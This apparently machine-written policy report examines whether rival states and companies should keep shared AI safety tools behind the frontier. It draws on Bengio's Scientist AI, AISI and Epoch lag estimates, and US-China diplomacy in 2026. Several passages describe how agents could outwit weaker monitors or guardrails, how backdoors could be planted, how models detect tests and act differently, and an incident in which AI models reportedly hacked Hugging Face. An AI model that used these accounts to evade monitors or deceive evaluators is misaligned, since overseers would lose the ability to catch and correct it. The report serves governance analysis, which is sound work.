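# Should shared AI safety tools be kept less capable than the best AI systems?

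## What shared safety tools are and how they can be kept behind the frontier

A shared safety tool is software, a model or a device that reduces the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) and that several independent or rival parties use or govern together. These parties may be competing companies, or states that distrust each other. They have reason to share because the harm from an AI accident or criminal misuse can spread far beyond the party that caused it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda by scientists from several countries, adds that a few conspicuous incidents anywhere could keep everyone from enjoying AI's benefits. Even competitors therefore gain from working together on some verification methods, risk-management standards and risk evaluations.

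A tool that rivals share is strongest when it uses the best available technology, but the owner of that technology may not want to hand it over, and the other side may not want to install it. Both sides may accept a weaker tool, but it may not work well enough to serve its purpose.

### What the tools do

Evaluation software runs tests on an AI model and records the results. One example is Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). A safeguard classifier screens the requests to a large model and its answers, and blocks the dangerous ones. LLM Guard is a software package that does this, and a company can put it around its chatbot. A flaw finder searches software for security holes so its owners can fix them. Cisco's Antares models do this, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, and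 anyone can download them.

A verification device lets one party check that another is keeping an agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a treaty between the United States and China as its model case. Inspectors could count AI chips to confirm where they are, and could re-run a computing job to confirm that the chips did what their owner declared. The paper assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars to defeat such checks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a state that limits its own AI while others carry on could end up at a strategic disadvantage. States may therefore refuse to accept limits unless they can confirm that others are keeping to them.

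The tool's own capability matters much more in some of these cases than in others. Inspect contains little AI of its own, and Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, judge that high-level frameworks like it probably do not require a state to reveal sensitive details of its infrastructure. They consider it more dangerous to share elicitation techniques, the methods testers use to draw the best performance out of a model, because a rival can use the same methods to improve its own systems. Flaw finders are the most awkward case, because the skill needed to find and close a security hole can also be used to break in.

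### Open to all, or governed jointly

Many shared tools are open for anyone to use but are not jointly controlled. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government testing bodies, used Inspect and a Singaporean platform called Moonshot in a pilot testing exercise. Bucknall and colleagues note that each platform was built by a single member, not through international cooperation.

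Under joint governance, the parties decide together what a tool contains, who may change it and when to update it. Only then can they make "keep it behind the frontier" a term of an agreement. If a tool is merely open, its maker decides how capable it is, and everyone else can only choose whether to use it. Joint development may also make each side more willing to trust the result, but Bucknall and colleagues warn that a participant could hide a backdoor in a verification system and then feign compliance. They suggest developing the system in the open and paying large rewards to anyone who finds a flaw in it.

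An open-weight model, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run, falls between these arrangements. Closed models stay on their developer's machines, and customers use them through an interface the developer controls. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that once a developer publishes the weights, users can run the model privately, and the developer permanently loses the power to alter it, monitor its use, ban users or withdraw it. An open-weight model would appeal to two rivals who need a common tool because neither could switch it off, though they also couldn't recall it.

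### The frontier and the capability gap

Here, "the frontier" means the most capable AI systems that exist at a given time, including unreleased ones. The capability gap is how far a tool is behind the frontier. It can be expressed as a difference in score on a stated measure, or as the number of months since a frontier system first reached the tool's current score on that measure.

Unreleased systems belong in the definition because developers use their newest models internally before selling them, and a safety tool may have to test or monitor those models. Outsiders can rarely measure unreleased systems, so published estimates of the gap compare a model with the best released system. The true gap is at least that large and probably larger.

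### Four ways to make a tool weaker

The bluntest method is to build the tool on an older model or chip. This makes the tool worse at everything, including capabilities that raised no concerns. For example, a consortium that could license the best closed model might instead use last year's open-weight model in its monitoring system.

Designers can also remove particular functions and leave the rest alone. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI (no relation to the Singaporean platform) announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model close to the frontier in general ability. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the company's unusually frank account of how it measured the model's ability to write working exploits, which are programs that use a software flaw to break in, and reduced that ability before publishing the weights. Such a reduction may not last. AISI finds that people who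 hold a model's weights can often easily reverse refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Adding a skill the model never learned would be harder than recovering one it has learned to withhold.

A cap on precision keeps all of a tool's functions but makes its measurements coarser. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, let its members fly over each other's territory only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. An AI version might be a meter that can measure a data centre's computing use only to the nearest tenth of its capacity. An output limit instead lets a capable tool report only agreed results, such as yes or no. The parties must then trust that the finer information stays inside the tool, whereas a tool with capped precision never collects it.

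Finally, the makers can finish a strong tool and delay its release. Anthropic did something similar with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it announced in April 2026 and that could build sophisticated exploits on its own. The company gave it only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). By September, the Chinese company Zhipu AI had released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with similarly strong abilities and, in the assessment of these Anthropic researchers, no meaningful safeguards. The gap created by a delay is temporary, and how long it lasts depends largely on competitors.

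### Choice and lack of means

Deliberate trailing means keeping a shared tool behind the frontier by choice. But many tools are behind because their makers lack money, chips or access to the best models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, the home of the strongest open-weight models. Kimi K3.1 Pro probably illustrates both causes. Its developer had every reason to make it as good as possible at most tasks and fell somewhat short, but deliberately limited its ability to write exploits.

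A shared safety tool is deliberately kept behind the frontier if its owners would turn down the best model in the world for it, even if the model were free. If they would accept the model, the tool is behind because they lack the means to upgrade it.

Whether a tool was kept behind the frontier deliberately affects what we can learn from it. If a tool fell behind because its funding ran out, we can use it to study how much less useful a tool becomes when it lags, but not whether restraint would win a suspicious rival's trust, because nobody exercised any restraint. Most of the available examples of weak tools are of this kind, so they shouldn't be treated as tests of deliberate restraint.

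### How far behind open-weight models are now

Open-weight models are the natural base for a shared tool that contains AI, since each party can run and examine its own copy. Because these models lag behind the best AI systems, such a tool starts out behind by the same amount, before anyone decides to weaken it.

In the newest estimate, dated 3 December 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) took the best open-weight model's score on an index that combines many tests and found the first day a publicly available closed model had matched it. The best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, against 368 for the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. An earlier Anthropic model had reached Kimi's level 93 days before. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. A government that would not accept a Chinese model inside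 a security tool therefore starts with a gap of about six months instead of three.

Kimi's lag was only 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. The other 29 days built up after that. A tool built on a fixed model falls another day behind every day, or effectively faster when the frontier speeds up, so even keeping it exactly three months behind would require regular updates.

Three months is near the low end of the estimates. The research group Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. That lag equaled 8 points on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, or the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch counted an open-weight model as having caught up unless the closed model was better by a statistically clear margin. Under a stricter rule, which required the open-weight model to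 score higher, the lag rose to six months. Epoch's previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

Epoch AI gives two reasons why its figure may be too low. Leading closed laboratories do not always release their best models, and open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more to the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. The private figure matters more for a safety tool, because the tool will face situations that nobody published in advance.

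Estimates of the lag in cybersecurity, the skill a flaw finder needs, are also higher than Raschka's. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) put it at six to seven months in *The Epoch Brief*. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's cybersecurity index, scored 160, while the leading closed models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 171. In the summer, AISI had tested GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, which performed about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. In simulated networks, where a model must carry out a long attack by itself, the lag was nearly seven months, though AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it ran fewer of these tests. Both results were an improvement on the six to ten months AISI had measured through most of 2025. In April 2026, CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, placed another Chinese open-weight model,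 DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind in overall capability.

If rivals built a shared tool on today's best open-weight model, they could expect it to be about three months behind the best released systems in general ability and about six or seven months behind in cybersecurity. If they chose Kimi K3.1 Pro for a tool that finds flaws, the three-month figure would understate the gap, because the model's developer cut back one of the skills most relevant to that task.

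### A monitor that two rivals must accept

Two rival states might agree to keep their AI agents from copying themselves to outside computers. To enforce the agreement, each could install the same monitoring model in its largest data centres. The model, which works only if both states accept it, would read the agents' activity logs and alert both governments when it detects a breach.

The states have to decide how capable the monitor should be. One of them has the best AI and could build the monitor on it, but may hesitate to give its rival a frontier model to study and copy. The rival may also hesitate, because a very capable foreign system in its data centres might contain a backdoor or pick up secrets from the logs. Using an older open-weight model would ease some of these fears, but the monitor would then be several months behind the agents it watches, and the most advanced of them might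 evade it.

One answer is to keep shared tools behind the frontier on purpose, because rivals will more readily hand over and accept a tool that gives nobody an advantage, and the gain in participation (the number and importance of the parties that adopt a tool and keep using it) outweighs the loss in performance. The opposite answer is to keep them at the frontier, because a tool weaker than the systems it has to test, guard or watch will miss the dangers that matter most and give false assurance about the rest. A third answer is to leave the tool's capability alone and use output limits or tiered access. An output limit restricts what the tool reveals. Tiered access gives users different versions of the tool according to vetting or membership.

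Few authors defend any of these positions in exactly this form. Different parts of the arguments come from people writing about arms control, open-source software or cyber defence, often to answer a different question. This report therefore credits each premise to the people who hold it, though they may not accept the conclusion it is used to support.

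## The case for keeping shared tools behind the frontier

The argument for deliberately keeping shared tools behind the frontier starts with the fact that either side can refuse them. The country or company with the best AI will not share a tool that gives away its lead, and its rivals will not install a tool they cannot inspect. A tool that many parties use does more good than a somewhat stronger one that few use, so the parties should choose a tool weak enough for everyone to accept.

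The conclusion also depends on the assumption that the parties now staying away do so because the tool is too capable, and would join if it were weaker. If they have other reasons, a weaker tool would perform worse without attracting new members.

### What a leader risks by sharing

*A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict access to their models in China, and that the United States has accused China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American systems. If an American company built a shared monitor on its best model and handed over a copy, it would give away the capabilities it now tries to protect.

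Bucknall and colleagues describe four risks that a state runs when it works with a rival on technical AI safety.

Work on shared safety tools may advance the global frontier. A state that hoped to be the only one with a new capability is then worse off, even if its rival gains no more than it does. Some research might increase dangerous capabilities so much that a state should not pursue it even alone.

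Cooperation may also help a rival catch up. The rival can apply the project's results to its own systems, or learn from the people and resources the project gives it access to. This worries a state that is ahead or believes it is.

Secrets unrelated to AI can also leak. Researchers may need detailed knowledge of a country's power grid or telephone network to estimate how much damage an AI system could do by hacking it. A government that studied this with a rival would have to reveal its own vulnerabilities.

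Finally, cooperation may create opportunities for sabotage. A partner could plant a backdoor in a system that the project lets it work on, or misuse computing power that the others contributed.

### Capability spillover

Joint safety work can advance AI because some safety techniques also make models better at their tasks. This side effect is called capability spillover. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and mark the ones they prefer. Developers train a second model to predict these preferences, then adjust the first model so that its answers score well with the second.

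When a model is trained on people's ratings of its answers, it learns to give fewer harmful answers if people mark those down. But people also prefer answers that follow their instructions and solve their problem, so the same training makes the model more useful. If two rivals had developed this method together as a safety measure, each would have ended up with a better product.

Sharing a technique causes much less spillover when everyone already has it. Rivals would give away almost nothing by sharing a textbook version of this training method today, but an improved version that one laboratory had kept to itself could be valuable. Spillover is therefore a good reason to build shared tools from older technology.

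### Which kinds of cooperation are easier

Bucknall and colleagues judge four areas of cooperation against the four risks. The first, verification, covers methods for confirming claims about an AI system or the computers it runs on. Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as a common format for reporting AI accidents. Infrastructure is the hardware and software that safety researchers use. Evaluations are methods for testing what models can do.

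| Area | Advances the global frontier | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes secrets | Allows sabotage or misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

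These ratings are expert judgements, not measurements, and none is higher than moderate.

Protocols do best because drafting one mostly means writing down what all sides already know, and nobody needs access to anyone else's models. The remaining danger is political, because states and companies sometimes use international standards to favour themselves.

Verification does nearly as well because it checks a claim the owner has already made. An inspector who confirms how much computing a training run used does not learn how to train a better model. The parties can also limit the checks to properties they all know about in advance. Some secrets may still leak. An inspector inside a data centre might notice what security systems it has, and designers of a checking device for AI chips may need to know the chips in detail.

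Infrastructure is a harder case because it has many uses. A computing cluster for safety research could also train dangerous models, although the other partners would be more likely to notice this on a shared cluster than on a private one.

Sharing evaluations is a problem mainly because the elicitation techniques can improve a rival's models. Researchers found that models did much better on many tasks when told to "think step by step", and developers later put that instruction into some of their products. Tests for biological, chemical or hacking abilities also contain specialist knowledge that governments guard.

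Bucknall and colleagues' explanation of why protocols are safe also suggests a rule about capability, which is that a shared tool should be built only from what every party already has. They do not argue for weaker tools themselves, since their ratings compare kinds of work, not levels of capability. They also do not conclude that rivals should avoid the two harder areas, and they did not try to measure the benefits of any of the four.

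A shared tool that contains an AI model could be kept behind the frontier by building it on the best open-weight model. The leading developer would then reveal nothing through the model itself, though it might still reveal something through the examples it uses to train the tool. The tool would lag the frontier by some months, which is a modest drawback for many purposes if accepting it persuades a reluctant leader to take part.

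### Which risks a weaker tool reduces

Making a shared tool less capable clearly reduces two of the four risks, because old technology does not advance the frontier or help a rival that already has that technology.

Keeping shared tools behind the frontier does much less to protect secrets. A test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon contains the same sensitive knowledge whether the model is old or new. A cap on precision does protect secrets, but an older model has access to the same information as a newer one if both read the same logs.

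Sabotage is also possible at any level of capability. A state could hide a backdoor in last year's model as well as in this year's. Open development and rewards for finding flaws would help protect a strong tool too.

A leader that mainly fears losing its advantage therefore has good reason to prefer a weaker tool, but if it mainly fears espionage or sabotage, it should care more about what the tool can access, who built it and who has examined it.

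### What a rival can accept

A state that receives a monitor for its data centres wants to be sure that the device does nothing but monitor. Simple equipment is easier to check fully, which is why physicists have built prototype warhead-inspection devices around processors from the 1970s. Early permissive action links, which are coded locks for nuclear weapons, were also simple enough, as Bucknall and colleagues note, that the United States could explain them to the Soviet Union without revealing sensitive weapons information.

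This reasoning only partly applies to AI. A large model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read line by line, whether the model is old or new. A much smaller model might be easier to study, but a model six months behind the frontier isn't necessarily small. To examine a model properly, a suspicious state needs its own copy of the weights and the freedom to test it in private. Open-weight models offer both, but they trail the frontier, so a state that insists on having its own copy will usually get a weaker tool as a side effect.

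An incident in the summer of 2026 shows how much control over a tool can matter to its users. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later told the United Nations Security Council that his staff first tried to defend themselves with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked them, so they fought the attack with an open model from China (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). That model was probably less capable than the best closed ones, but the staff could use it as they needed.

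### Why membership might matter more than strength

Favoring wide participation is easiest to defend when a tool needs everyone's consent. A monitor meant for two rival states is useless if either one rejects it, however good it is. A weaker monitor that both install will at least catch poorly hidden violations.

Other tools do not depend on membership in this way. A company that checks its own software with a flaw finder benefits even if no other company uses the tool, and it may lose more from a weaker tool than it gains from new members.

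Adding more parties can also slow a project. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor funded jointly by several rival powers, is nine years behind schedule, and Bucknall and colleagues note that private fusion companies are on course to overtake it. A shared AI tool with many owners might fall behind in the same way, even if nobody intended it to.

### How few parties take part today

American and Chinese researchers already work together. They write more scientific papers with each other than researchers from any other two countries do. In AI safety, China has been the main source of foreign co-authors for American researchers since 2017, according to Bucknall and colleagues, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

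Governments have done much less. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in New York and proposed a system for warning each other of AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks did not cover US export controls on chips. Within a week, at the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting in November, and a communication channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one calls the subject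 "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese one calls it AI.

The governments left unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what each side would have to report, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. As of 17 November, they had not made public who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Their announcements provide for no shared software, model or device apart from the channel itself.

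In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release, which would be closer to sharing a tool (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). By Bucknall and colleagues' ratings, exchanging procedures would carry little risk, and exchanging elicitation techniques would carry more.

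When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety, but accounts differ on whether the two leaders reached a new agreement on AI. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions none, while BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports one. The two governments may therefore have gone further than the Chinese account indicates.

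A broader effort, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, dates from 9 November. France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed it, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that China, Google and Meta did not sign, and neither did the United States, although Bessent took part in the meeting.

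The signatories of the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) want common evaluation tools that "keep pace with advances in frontier model capabilities", which is the opposite of deliberately keeping them behind. There is little reason to think this goal put off those who didn't sign. The declaration sets no shared risk limits, and there was no finished tool that anyone could have found too strong. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have some of the most valuable technology to protect, both signed.

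In July 2026, China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. That is far more countries than signed the Paris Call, but neither group includes both of the states whose participation matters most.

### Whether politics is the real obstacle

The main objection to deliberately keeping shared tools behind the frontier is that parties may stay away for political reasons that weakening the tools would not remove. Several events in 2026 support this objection. In September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, shortly before he received Xi at the White House, he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is". When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development and continued limits on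 chip sales to China, the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* described his remarks as a "Cold War playbook". In the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, Dylan Welch attributes the low expectations for the September summit to the two countries' different priorities, politics and business models.

None of these complaints is about how capable a shared tool would be. A government that objects to foreign control of its AI would probably object to a foreign monitor built on a five-year-old model too.

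Supporters of weaker tools can reply that political and technical reasons are hard to separate. Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, which is what a leading country fears losing when it shares tools. Opponents could not use that argument against a tool that plainly gives away no advantage. Such a tool might also be ready for use if a serious accident changed the politics. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University made a similar point to the Associated Press before the summit, saying that a formal agreement might be nearly impossible but that the two leaders could create political space by acknowledging that AI poses risks to both countries.

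The incident channel fits this reply fairly well. Trump publicly rejected new guardrails in the same week that his government agreed to the channel, which requires neither side to hand over technology or accept limits on its AI. Bucknall and colleagues place incident standards under protocols, the area with the lowest risks, so the two governments began where that analysis would suggest.

Even so, the channel is weak evidence for deliberately keeping shared tools behind the frontier. Better evidence would be a case in which a state refused a strong tool and then accepted a weaker version. Neither the September agreement nor the Paris Call is such a case, because nobody offered the absent or reluctant parties a choice between two versions.

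Weakening a shared tool could drive some parties away. Pakistan, a founding member of the Chinese-led organization, warned the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". China wants looser controls on AI chips, but the United States imposed new ones around the time of the Shenzhen summit, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). Governments that already feel shut out of the best technology may see a deliberately weak tool as another way of excluding them.

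How states react to a less capable tool will probably depend on what the tool is for. A state may welcome a less capable monitor in its own data centres, because it is exposed to whatever the monitor can do there. It has no such reason to want a less capable tool for finding software flaws, which it would use to protect its own hospitals and banks.

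## The case for keeping shared tools at the frontier

A flaw finder competes with people looking for the same flaws, and a monitor competes with the agents it watches. Both become less effective as the frontier advances, even if the tools themselves don't change. This problem underlies four arguments for giving shared tools the best available technology: a tool must understand what it guards, attackers use the best systems they can get, serious users abandon weak tools, and weak tools that stay in use give false assurance.

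### A guard must understand what it guards

The best-known advocate of this argument is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award, his field's highest prize. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that is building an AI system to supervise other AI systems. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* quotes him as saying that a guardrail AI, which checks each action an agent proposes and blocks the harmful ones, must be "at least as smart as the AI agent" it monitors.

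Bengio gave his reasons in an April 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation with a podcast on AI risk. He said that one of the two kinds of monitor companies use is a small neural network that predicts particular harms. It is cheap to run, but neural networks always make some mistakes, and a smarter agent that learns what the monitor has rejected in the past may work out which harmful actions it will wrongly accept.

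The other kind is a full-scale language model. It is harder to outwit, but Bengio doesn't trust it, because he thinks its training may have given it hidden goals. He compares it to a prison guard who can be corrupted.

### How Scientist AI would work

Bengio proposes a design called Scientist AI, which is meant to be both capable and honest. Its central part is a predictor that estimates the probability that a given statement is true. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compares Scientist AI to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without acting like one.

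*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account. Before training, software labels most of the text as claims somebody made. "The Earth is flat" is recorded as something a particular person said. Only a few kinds of statement, such as proven theorems and direct measurements, count as facts. The predictor learns to explain why people made the claims they did. Training rewards it for explaining existing data and never for what happens after someone acts on its answers, so it should have no reason to prefer one outcome to another.

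When the predictor serves as a guardrail, a separate program uses it to estimate how much a proposed action would increase the risk of a specific harm. The increase is measured in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If an action raises the probability of harm from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the odds rise about tenfold and the log-odds rise by about 2.3. A guardrail with a threshold of 2 would block that action, but a threshold of 3 would allow it. Bengio thinks society should choose the threshold, so rivals who shared the tool would have to agree on one.

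Bengio and colleagues prove that, under stated assumptions, this training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause serious harm, a predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions, which is rare, and nothing in the training favours it. The proof does not cover misuse, or honest mistakes that come from too little data or computing power. It therefore addresses the risk that a safety tool is corrupt, but not the risk that it is too weak to understand what it monitors. If a predictor cannot work out what a piece of code does, its estimate of the danger will be of little use, even if it is honest.

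Bengio expects an unsure predictor to give a probability far from both 0 and 1, which would usually lead the guardrail to reject the action. A weak but honest guardrail might therefore block safe actions more often than it allows harmful ones. The danger arises when it confidently judges a harmful action safe, and a smarter agent is better at finding such actions.

### LawZero's progress in 2026

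LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*. So far it has mainly produced theory and small experiments. One study on its research page tested whether language models can detect disturbances to their own internal activity. The study used open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models have.

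LawZero had about 40 staff in July, according to *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026). That month it announced a donation of computing resources from the chipmaker Nvidia (LawZero, 2026). In September, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million, which will help pay for a Berlin office and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada (LawZero, 2026).

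Bengio told Wiblin that he hopes to prove the method on small models and then persuade companies or governments to pay for a large one. Retraining an existing model would be cheaper, but the mathematical guarantee would be lost. His team also found that most of the open-weight models it tried did worse on standard benchmarks after a little retraining on any data, probably because their developers had fitted them to those benchmarks. A consortium that turned an open-weight model into a shared monitor might therefore get a weaker tool than the model's scores suggest.

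Wiblin notes that critics think Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter, because the frontier moves so fast and is so expensive to match. Any group that promised to keep a shared tool at the frontier would also have to pay that expense, again with every new generation of models.

### How smart the guard has to be

Bengio's requirement is less strict than his 2025 remark suggests. In the April interview he said that a guardrail needs less computing power than the agent it watches, because it specialises in predicting harm. He also agreed with Wiblin that an independent judge has value even if it is much less intelligent, and he expects a rough early guardrail to reduce the risks somewhat. A shared monitor could be months behind in general ability and still predict harm well enough, though how far behind it could be would have to be measured.

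Rivals, however, cannot use one of his main safeguards, which is to train the agent and the guardrail together so that the agent never learns to exploit the guardrail's weak points. If someone trains an agent separately to defeat the guardrail, he considers the situation "hopeless". Two states that installed a common monitor would each train their agents in private and have a copy of the monitor to practise on. His argument is therefore stronger for a tool that rivals share than for one a company uses on its own models.

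The best reply is that some guards need very little intelligence. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) tested symbolic guardrails, which are fixed rules in ordinary code. In 20 to 78 percent of task runs without these guardrails, AI agents broke rules that such code can enforce. The guardrails made those violations impossible, and the agents did their tasks at least as well as before. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes similar checks on an agent's tool calls (requests to run other software). Each check lets the call through, blocks it or sends it back with a correction, and a human gets an alert if the agent keeps failing.

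A more intelligent agent can't persuade its way around a fixed rule, but it may find something harmful that no rule forbids. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, finds that rules take a lot of human effort and don't generalise well. Larger language models usually defend better than smaller ones, but they are slower and need more computing power.

Making a guard more capable cannot make it perfect. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no algorithm can block every dangerous program without also blocking some harmless ones. Doing so would require deciding correctly, for every program, whether it is dangerous, and no algorithm can do that. The paper also proves that a finite blacklist always lets some dangerous programs through.

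Simple tools are enough where the parties can write down in advance exactly what they forbid. Two states could use decades-old equipment to enforce a ban on connections from a data centre to unapproved addresses. But they would need tools much closer to the frontier to recognise an agent that is copying itself out in disguise through connections the rules allow.

### Attackers use the best they can get

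Attackers aren't bound by a consortium's limit on how capable its shared tools can be. If the consortium's tool for finding flaws is six months behind the best AI systems, an attacker with a newer model can find flaws that the members looked for and missed, and the attacker needs only one.

Some AI companies use this reasoning in their plans for defence. OpenAI's biodefence plan of June 2026 argues for giving trusted defenders frontier capability while building safeguards for it, according to a summary by The Context (2026). Anthropic acted on a similar idea when it gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders first.

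These arguments support giving the best tools to trusted, vetted users, but a shared safety tool may also go to rivals. If the most likely attacker is a member of the consortium, a frontier tool for finding flaws helps the attack as well as the defence. Many criminals also cannot easily get the best closed models and may have to rely on open-weight ones, in which case a tool built on the best open-weight model would roughly match what they have. The argument is most persuasive when the attacker is a state with leading AI laboratories of its own, but such a state is also the hardest party to share with.

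### Serious users leave a weak tool

A company with powerful agents will compare a shared monitor with the best one it can build itself. As Wiblin understands Anthropic's report on Mythos, the company tried other models as monitors but settled on having Mythos monitor itself because it was smarter. He pointed out to Bengio that this is an odd choice if the company doesn't fully trust Mythos. A company that accepts this drawback for the sake of capability is unlikely to rely on a shared monitor that is months behind the best models.

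Sam Ramadori, who runs LawZero with Bengio, seems to expect users to be demanding. He told Patriquin that he would celebrate if other companies' models became so safe that LawZero's product was "only 10 per cent better" and nobody bought it. A shared tool that was worse than its users' own tools would be even less likely to be adopted. The leading developers, whose systems most need watching, would probably be the first to stop using it.

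Companies wouldn't necessarily have to choose, though. Bengio wants them to add his guardrail to the monitors they already have, and a second monitor can be worth having if it makes different mistakes from the first.

Users may also give up a strong tool for one they control, as Hugging Face's staff did during the attack on their company. Governments will also pay for control. *Feds will now pay 80 percent of costs* (Nichols, 2026) reports that Canada will cover 80 percent of computing costs under one of its AI funds if the recipient buys from a "sovereign" provider. When Canada backed LawZero, the country's AI minister, Evan Solomon, promised AI built "on Canadian terms", according to *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Riehl, 2026).

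Canada wasn't turning down a shared safety tool in either case, but if a close ally of the United States is this concerned about dependence, a rival would probably be more reluctant to put an American frontier monitor in its data centres. Countries without leading laboratories have the most to gain from such a tool because they can't build their own, but they also have the most reason to fear depending on it.

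Bengio would like a coalition of governments, at first democratic ones, to fund the most advanced systems together and share control of them, so that no single government could dominate the others. Wiblin objected that such a coalition might oppress the countries outside it. Canada and Germany have made a small start by funding LawZero together, but they are allies, and it is much less clear that rivals could do the same.

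### False assurance

A weak shared tool can do harm even if everyone keeps using it. Imagine that several companies and governments share a test of whether an AI model can break into a computer network by itself. The test gives the model a simulated network, lets it enter one command at a time and stops it after 100 commands. They have agreed that any model that succeeds in at least 10 of 50 attempts needs strict safeguards. When they designed the test, this setup was the best known way to bring out a model's hacking ability, and the strongest model succeeded 4 times.

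A year later, a new model succeeds 6 times, few enough to pass. By then, users routinely let models keep notes, run several copies at once and enter thousands of commands. Under those conditions, the new model would have succeeded 30 times. The test was run honestly and scored correctly, but it no longer shows what the model can do, and the members release the model with light safeguards.

Some invented probabilities show how much damage this can do. Suppose the members think there is a 30 percent chance that a new model is dangerous, and their test catches 90 percent of dangerous models and never fails a harmless one. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 4 percent. If the test has aged and now catches only 20 percent of dangerous models, the chance after a pass is still about 26 percent. Members who don't know that the test has aged will act as if the risk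 were 4 percent. Without any test, they would still assume 30 percent and would probably be more careful.

Some models may also pass a test because they recognise it. Bengio said in April that the most advanced systems detect when someone is testing them and behave differently. A test that many parties have used for years is presumably easier to recognise than a new one.

Guardrails can create false assurance too. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) examines how developers can use secure hardware to prove that their agent ran a particular guardrail. The guardrail has to be open source, so a dishonest developer can study it and find a way around it. A financial news agent could then show a valid proof while giving its users false advice. The paper recommends accepting proofs only for guardrails that count as best practice, and predicts that most casual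 users will leave that judgement to the community. Users would trust a tool backed by several governments in the same way, even if it was no longer effective.

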